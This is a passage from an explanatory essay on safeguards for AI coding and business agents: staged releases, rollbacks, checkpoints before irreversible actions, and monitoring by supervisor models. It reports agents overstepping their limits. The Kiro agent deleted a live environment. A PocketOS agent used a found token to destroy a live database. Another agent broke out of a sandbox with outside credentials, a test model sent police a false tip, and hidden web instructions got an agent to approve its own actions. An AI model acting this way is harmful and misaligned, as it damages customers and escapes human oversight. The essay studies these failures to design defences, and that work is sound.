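The schedule protects very well against faults that show up the same morning, but hardly at all against those that take weeks to appear. Amazon, according to paddo, deploys a change to one machine first and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. That rollout would catch more of the slow faults, but it also delays good changes. If a change fixes a security hole, some of Amazon's customers remain exposed for most of that week.

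Faults in changes to AI products often take time to appear. In April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. One of them, an instruction to write less, made the code worse. Internal tests had found no problem. Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for such changes, but paddo points out that releasing a change to 5% of users for a few hours reveals nothing if the problem appears only in complaints three weeks later.

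### What automatic checks notice

Many companies let software stop a release without waiting for a person. According to paddo, Stripe deployed its payment services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18%. Stripe hasn't said how many of these rollbacks were false alarms. Even if half were, the checks stopped about 550 faulty versions. An unnecessary rollback usually requires little more than a second attempt at deployment.

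Such checks detect only problems that show up in the measurements their designers chose. The double discount causes no error messages: the page loads, the payment succeeds and the customer is pleased. Netflix compares the new version with the old one statistically. A similar comparison could reveal the fault at the ticket site, but only if someone had included the average discount among the measurements.

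A small release also protects the remaining users only if faults in the new version don't affect the old one, and they can when both versions share a database, as they do on the ticket site. If the new version deletes the column of promotional codes as soon as it starts, the old version, which still serves 99% of requests, queries a column that no longer exists, and the whole site can go down.

Teams can separate the deployment from the release with a feature flag, a setting that turns part of the program on or off. The company deploys the discount code with the flag off, then turns it on for 1% of members. If prices look wrong, anyone with access can turn it off in seconds without deploying anything. But someone has to build the flag in advance, and turning it off doesn't restore the deleted column.

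### The Kiro incident at Amazon

An agent with enough access can skip all these stages by changing the live system directly. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that this had happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, though Amazon disputes the cause.

The newspaper's account comes from four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it, and the change did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

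Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It described the event as brief but did not say how long it lasted.

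The two accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests. An engineer had overly broad permissions, and the agent used them to delete an environment. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But a script deletes an environment only if someone has written it to do so, and according to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose the deletion itself. Amazon's statement doesn't address this difference, which matters because broad permissions are more dangerous when the program using them decides its own actions.

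Deleting and recreating an environment is a sensible repair in a sandbox or staging, where nobody is using it. It may even count as reversible, since the environment comes back. In the live system, customers had no service until the environment was rebuilt. It is unclear from the published accounts why the rebuilding took so long or whether anyone lost data.

Amazon's division into regions limited the damage as a gradual release would, because customers in other regions kept the service. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a good remedy whether the engineer or the agent was at fault, since a second person can stop a careless action by either, though critics could fairly ask why a company would respond to a user error by adding a check that also applies to its agents.

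It is unclear whether an agent was involved in the second outage. The Financial Times linked it to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

A similar dispute followed in March over outages at Amazon's shopping site. Fortune reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal page. If so, a person made the change, and no restriction on the agent's own actions would have prevented it.

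By August 2026, at least one Amazon team had divided the work differently, using an agent to investigate faults in the service behind Kiro. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that reading accounts for 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent diagnosed the fault and recommended an action in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer then decided what to do. This provides most of the time savings without letting the agent change the live system, which seems better than letting it repair the fault unsupervised.

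### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the ticket site goes ahead with the full release, and 30 minutes later someone notices the double discounts. Rolling back takes a few minutes because the company has kept the previous version of the code, and after that new customers see the correct prices.

The rollback does not correct the 2,000 purchases made at the wrong price. If each customer paid £5 too little, the company will probably accept the £10,000 loss, since asking for the money would annoy people who did nothing wrong. If the fault had charged them too much, the company would owe 2,000 refunds. Either way, the company needs a list of the affected orders. paddo recommends writing the code for such corrections before a release, which is good advice because a team is likely to make new mistakes during an incident.

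Nor does the rollback restore the deleted database column. The old code expects to find promotional codes there, so it may crash as soon as it starts, and the company then has two versions that don't work. The usual solution is to put off the deletion:

1. Add the new table and leave the old column in place.
2. Deploy a version that writes to both.
3. Wait until the team is confident that it won't need the old version again.
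4. Delete the column.

Either version of the code can run until the last step. This applies Gray's rule to a database change, since the step that nobody can undo comes after all the checking. The method requires some extra storage and a second deployment. An agent that has been told to leave the database tidy may remove the unused column too early, so a team should make the deletion a separate task with its own approval.

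If the column has already been deleted, a backup may still contain it. Railway has extended its continuous backup to MySQL databases, with seven days of history, according to its changelog. If the ticket site had turned this on beforehand, the team would have seven days after the deletion to copy the promotional codes back, without losing the tickets sold since.

Some copies are outside the company's control. Web browsers and delivery networks store copies of pages to load them faster, so customers may see the wrong price for a while after the company has corrected it. Mobile apps are harder to correct because a company can't roll back an app on its customers' phones. It can only publish a corrected version and wait for people to install it. For this reason, paddo recommends releasing risky app features switched off, so that the company can turn them on and off from its own servers.

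Software published for others to use is even harder to roll back. If the agent releases the discount code as a public package, the company can withdraw it, but copies will remain on the computers of people who have downloaded it and in programs that already contain it. The company can publish a repaired version, and most users will want it, because nobody benefits from a faulty discount.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the company that published them can't take them back. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model and share it. If the company later finds that the model gives dangerous help and releases a safer version, people who want that help have no reason to switch. The company can first test the model in a sandbox and offer it to a few users through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, but it has to finish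 reviewing the weights before anyone can download them.

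## Checks before an irreversible action, and the agent's own caution

A company releases a model's weights once, so it can review them for weeks first. An agent that handles customer orders may take a dozen irreversible actions in one task, and the reviewer has to judge each one while the task is still under way. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI models that explain an agent's mistakes well afterwards are also good at stopping them beforehand.

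### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis simulated an online shop's back office. Agents running on small models paid compensation for late deliveries, carried out product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated refund policy or a second customer with the same name. After each attempt at a task, a program compared the shop's records with the correct result, down to the cent.

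In one part of the experiment, another model reviewed runs that had failed. It read the full record and knew that the run had failed, but not why. It then named one step and one action that the agent should have taken there instead. The software tested this answer as follows:

1. It restored the shop to its exact state before that step.
2. It carried out the reviewer's action in place of the agent's.
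3. It let the same agent finish the task alone.
4. It did all this five times, and then five more times with the agent's original action as a placebo.

The placebo matters because an agent that restarts halfway through a task may avoid its mistake by luck. When the software restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. The reviewer's score is therefore a difference, in percentage points:

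causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the placebo.

In one run, an agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries but sent an email that failed the final check. Seven reviewers rewrote the email. After each rewrite, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in five for the placebo, so each of these reviewers scored +80. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, which was worse than the three successes in five with the placebo, so this reviewer scored −60.

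Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. The highest-scoring of the 13 reviewers, xAI's Grok 4.7, scored +51.3, though the reviewers' scores were too close to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no reviewer could repair.

In the other part of the experiment, a model supervised the run as it unfolded. It saw each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment and declaration that the task was finished before the action took effect, and could replace one of these actions per run. The supervisors watched 87 runs, the same 62 failures and 25 successes, without knowing which were which. Four models did both jobs, with these scores on the 62 failures:

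| Model | Reviewing afterwards | Supervising live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

The differences come from unrounded scores, and only the one for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically clear. Sol did detect trouble, intervening in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones. But it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. In 40% of the failing runs, Sol intervened before the point it identified as decisive when it later reviewed the run. A company could easily choose a poor live supervisor if it judged models by the quality of their explanations.

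The reviewers had two advantages that real reviewers lack. They knew that each run had failed, whereas an employee reading a log has to find the failures first. A real shop also can't undo an email that a customer has already read, but the reviewers could rely on a perfect undo because the software re-ran every earlier action and confirmed that each reply matched the original.

The +51.3 therefore measures how useful a diagnosis would be if the shop could undo the agent's actions. A live supervisor doesn't depend on undoing anything, and Gemini scored nearly as well supervising live as it did diagnosing afterwards. If refunds and emails are final, its live checks would still provide almost all of that benefit, but its diagnoses could help only with later runs.

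This is good evidence for checking first, but it comes from one simulated company, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures. All the supervisors were also models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people supervise. 71% of the supervised runs were heading for failure, a far higher rate than any business would tolerate.

Suppose instead that 5% of 1,000 runs would fail without intervention, and that Gemini performs as it did in the test, where it intervened in 59 of 62 failing runs and two of 25 successful ones. It would intervene in about 48 of the 50 failing runs and 76 of the 950 successful ones, and it would prevent about 23 failures, or one for every five to six interventions. The unnecessary interventions did almost no harm in the simulation, because the agent still completed its task, but they would be more of a burden if each one required phoning an employee.

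### What developers publish about their checkpoints

The simulation had a checkpoint before every irreversible action. Checkpoints in agents that people use are much harder to locate, because the 63 public papers and documents in Shi and DiFranzo's audit rarely described checkpoints or recovery clearly.

Most of them did mention these safeguards. Forty partially described checkpoints, and 38 partially described recovery. Shi and DiFranzo counted a phrase such as "human in the loop" as partial unless the document explained when the human steps in and for which kinds of action. This is strict but fair, since a person who reviews a payment after it has gone out is in the loop in some sense but can't stop it.

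They also looked for checkers that were independent of the agent, but only four documents clearly described one. A second call to the same model did not automatically count as independent, because a checker with the same information as the agent may share its mistakes. If an agent wrongly identifies a database as part of the staging environment, a checker that reads only the agent's summary will probably make the same mistake.

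Public documents can't show how many companies have checkpoints they don't describe. Many of the 63 were research papers on other topics, so their authors had little reason to describe an approval process. A documented checkpoint may also fail in use. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between documented controls, controls observed in operation, and controls that change an outcome. Their audit covers only documentation. ReplayRCA measures changes in outcomes, but only for supervisors that its authors set up themselves.

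### How software decides when to ask

One of the clearer public descriptions comes from Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*. Magentic-UI is an experimental agent from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers give each type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The software asks the user to approve or reject the action.
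- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. The action goes ahead.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model reads the proposed action and what has happened so far, and decides whether to ask the user.

The difficult decisions fall under the "maybe" label. A button marked "Continue", for example, may open another page or place an order. The developers instruct the judging model to ask whenever it is unsure, and before the agent submits a form, sends an email or buys something. A judge that followed these instructions would have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, although in an automated test nobody would have been there to answer.

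Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the agent for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Half of them thought it should not have asked before adding an item to a shopping cart. They wanted it to ask before payments, and individual participants mentioned emails and subscriptions. This roughly matches the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions, since a shopper can empty a cart but can't always cancel an order. Four people wanted the option to change an action as well as approve or reject it.

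The study recorded what people liked but did not measure how many mistakes they caught. There is some reason for doubt, since one participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

A checkpoint also has to be out of the agent's reach. None of 24 staged attacks succeeded against Magentic-UI's normal settings. With the safeguards switched off, instructions hidden in web pages got the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions.

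AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives companies a similar scheme for their own agents. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. AWS recommends enforcing these tiers at a gateway that requests pass through before they take effect, so that the agent can't simply ignore them. However, an agent that runs its own code and finds a token, like the one at PocketOS, may be able to bypass the gateway by contacting a service directly.

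The middle tier relies on after-the-fact review, so it works as screening only if the operator can respond while the action can still be undone. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility, but a company that uses this tier should also record how long each action stays reversible.

AWS also advises against letting an agent wait forever for a reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request should go to a second reviewer, or the agent should fall back to a safe default. As with payment holds, the safe default depends on the action. Doing nothing is safe for a deletion, but not for a grant application due at midnight.

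### Does this bring back the old burden?

Later review was appealing because people didn't have to approve everything in advance. A reasonable objection to checkpoints is that they bring this work back. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that a system in which a human approves every action loses most of the benefit of automation. They say that either the human starts approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe product without the approvals takes over the market.

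Their argument against approving every action is strong, but it is much weaker when only irreversible actions need approval. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 tool calls in a night would need only about four approvals.

In practice, though, software can't pick out exactly those four. If it also stops 5% of the other 496 calls, the user gets 25 unnecessary requests, for a total of 29. Only 14% of those requests concern irreversible actions, and a user who has just approved six harmless ones may not read the seventh. Requests also added up quickly with Waghmare and Sufi's cautious guard. Better classification would therefore improve safety as well as reduce the number of requests, because people would have more reason to read the ones that remain.

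Delay can be a bigger problem than the number of requests. If the agent needs approval at 2 a.m. and the employee arrives at 9 a.m., everything that depends on that step waits seven hours. The agent can often set the action aside and do other work, so in the morning the employee finds four drafts or orders to approve, along with the finished work. This keeps much of what Patil and colleagues liked about later review, because the employee judges a written email instead of a plan to write one.

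Some actions are hard to judge even just before they happen. If PocketOS's founder had received the request "Delete this volume?" with a long identification number, he might have assumed, as the agent did, that the volume belonged to the staging environment. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that a request show the exact effect and the remaining alternatives. "This volume holds the live bookings database, which a customer changed 12 seconds ago" would have been far more likely to stop him. The software has to get that information from the hosting provider, because the agent's description would have repeated its mistake.

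The objection is therefore partly right, because people do have to go back to approving some actions in advance, and a few of those decisions will take real effort. But later review was never a substitute for advance approval of irreversible actions, so the checkpoint doesn't duplicate it.

### When there is no undo and no checkpoint

At PocketOS, nobody had to confirm the deletion and the company couldn't reverse it. Two other protections could still have helped. The company could have limited what the agent could reach, which Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, or the agent could have decided not to delete anything.

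A simple model shows how these protections combine. Let *m* be the chance that an agent attempts a harmful deletion during a task, *a* the chance that it has the access to carry it out, *c* the chance that no checkpoint stops it, and *u* the chance that nobody can undo it. If these chances are independent, the chance of a lasting loss is

*m* × *a* × *c* × *u*.

Suppose an agent has *m* = 1% and full access, so *a* = 1. If a company's checkpoints stop 80% of bad deletions and its backups reverse 90% of the rest, the chance of a loss on each task is 0.01 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or two in 10,000. Without checkpoints or backups, it is 100 in 10,000. A more careful agent that attempts half as many bad deletions would prevent one loss per 10,000 tasks in the company with these protections and 50 in the company without them.

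The chances aren't independent, because a reckless agent can weaken the other protections. The PocketOS agent gained extra access by finding a token, and Magentic-UI's agent approved its own actions when the safeguards were off. So the formula probably understates the value of caution.

Developers try to build this caution in through training and written guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. Its highest priority is that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, for example by telling it to stop an action. That priority protects the reviewer's power to intervene, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do when nobody is watching, as at PocketOS.

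For most decisions, Askell and Carlsmith prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. They make an exception where mistakes are so serious that people need to predict what the model will do. They write that humanity can get some things wrong in the transition to powerful AI, but that "we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". They mean mistakes on the scale of a civilisation, but the same reasoning applies to a small company's only database, so deleting the last copy of something is a good candidate for a firm rule.

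The rule would need careful wording. "Never delete live data without asking" might not have helped PocketOS, because the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. "Never delete anything until you have checked what it contains" would have covered the case, since it applies even when the agent is confident and wrong.

OpenAI (2025) addresses similar mistakes in the October version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. An assistant may misunderstand a task and delete files the user wanted to keep, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. To reduce these risks, OpenAI asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. The assistant may also understand the task but carry it out badly, and OpenAI's advice for that risk includes controlling side effects,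 expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent should fill in missing details by itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Reversibility is a sensible way to decide which details to fill in and which to ask about. If a user asks for a tidy folder, the agent can guess which subfolders to create, because the user can easily rename them, but it should ask before it empties the recycle bin.

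### Do models differ in the same setting?

Written guidance shows what a developer wants, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not always follow it. Tests of different models under the same conditions are better evidence of how much the choice of model matters.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one such test by Anthropic. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The more than twelvefold drop between the two Mythos versions is important because the PocketOS agent did its damage in much the same way.

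The low figure has two weaknesses as a reason for trust. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. And 3.1% is not very low for an agent that works all day. If its chances of reaching outside the sandbox were independent, then over 100 such situations the probability of at least one case would be

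1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

The agents in ReplayRCA also differed widely in accuracy, although they had the same tools and instructions. On late-delivery tasks, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash got the right result on the first attempt about 92% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna about 37% of the time. These differences reflect skill more than caution, but a lack of either can lead to a customer getting the wrong refund.

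A good record in one kind of work may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 29 of 30 late-delivery tasks. On the hardest product recalls, where some of the information was in photographs and QR codes, it succeeded in only three of ten, while Qwen succeeded in all 30 of its attempts. A company that had tested Haiku only on refunds would not have found this problem before letting it run recalls.

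### Does safety lie in the model or in its surroundings?

Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection to come from the systems around the model. Their main argument concerns misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the person does with it. Email filters and browser warnings work in either case. The model could judge better if it knew much more about the user, but giving it that much private information would create new security risks.

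Narayanan and Kapoor extend this to models that act against their users' intentions. They would still train models to behave well, and they agree that this training has reduced harmful and biased output. But they put more weight on limited access, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make actions reversible. Shi and DiFranzo similarly suggest that a weaker model with well-placed checkpoints may be more accountable than a stronger one with broad permissions and poor records.

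This approach keeps the protection in place when the model changes. Railway's 48-hour delay works for an agent running on any model, and also when an employee deletes something by mistake. A company can test the delay by deleting a spare volume and restoring it, but it can't test in the same way whether a model will be careful in a situation nobody has imagined.

The argument for giving the model's own dispositions more weight is that the people who design its environment also have to imagine those situations. Anthropic's test model used an online form to send the police a false tip, without breaking any of the rules it had been given. Ordinary software would have had trouble telling that form from a search box, but the model had read the page and was much better placed to realise that officers might act on what it wrote.

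Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model often lacks context when someone wants to misuse it. With accidents, however, the model may have context that the surrounding software lacks. Magentic-UI's developers found this when they had to determine which clicks were irreversible. They used another language model to decide, so even a safeguard outside the agent depended on a model's judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations won't give a system consequential work until it has proved reliable on less important work. A system that takes instructions absurdly literally would fail those early tests. The argument accurately describes how careful organisations intend to behave, but it assumes that a company knows what its agent can reach. PocketOS had given its agent a routine task in a staging environment, the kind of place where a system ought to prove itself, and the agent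 reached the live database from there.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to discourage poor control, because agents that make too many mistakes don't make business sense. This incentive works best when the agent's owner bears the consequences of its mistakes, and less well in cases like the false tip, where the risk fell on outsiders. They recognise this problem and favour regulation where companies can leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety.

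A company depends less on an agent's own caution when an action can be undone or must first pass a good checkpoint. If staff can restore a file exactly and in time, it matters less whether the agent that changed it was careful. A company can also often add an undo sooner than anyone can train a more careful model.

When an action is irreversible and nobody is there to ask, the same argument supports the other side, because the agent's own decision is the last one that matters. This doesn't make that decision reliable, since even Mythos 5.2 went outside its weakened sandbox in about one scenario in 32. But a company should compare how models behave in these situations, as well as how many tasks they complete.

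The two sides disagree more about how many actions will remain unprotected than about any particular action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep inventing new forms of control as AI spreads, which would leave fewer unprotected. But agents keep gaining access to new tools, and someone has to classify each one before a checkpoint can cover it. Until then, an agent that treats an unfamiliar "submit" button as possibly irreversible is safer than one that assumes it is harmless.
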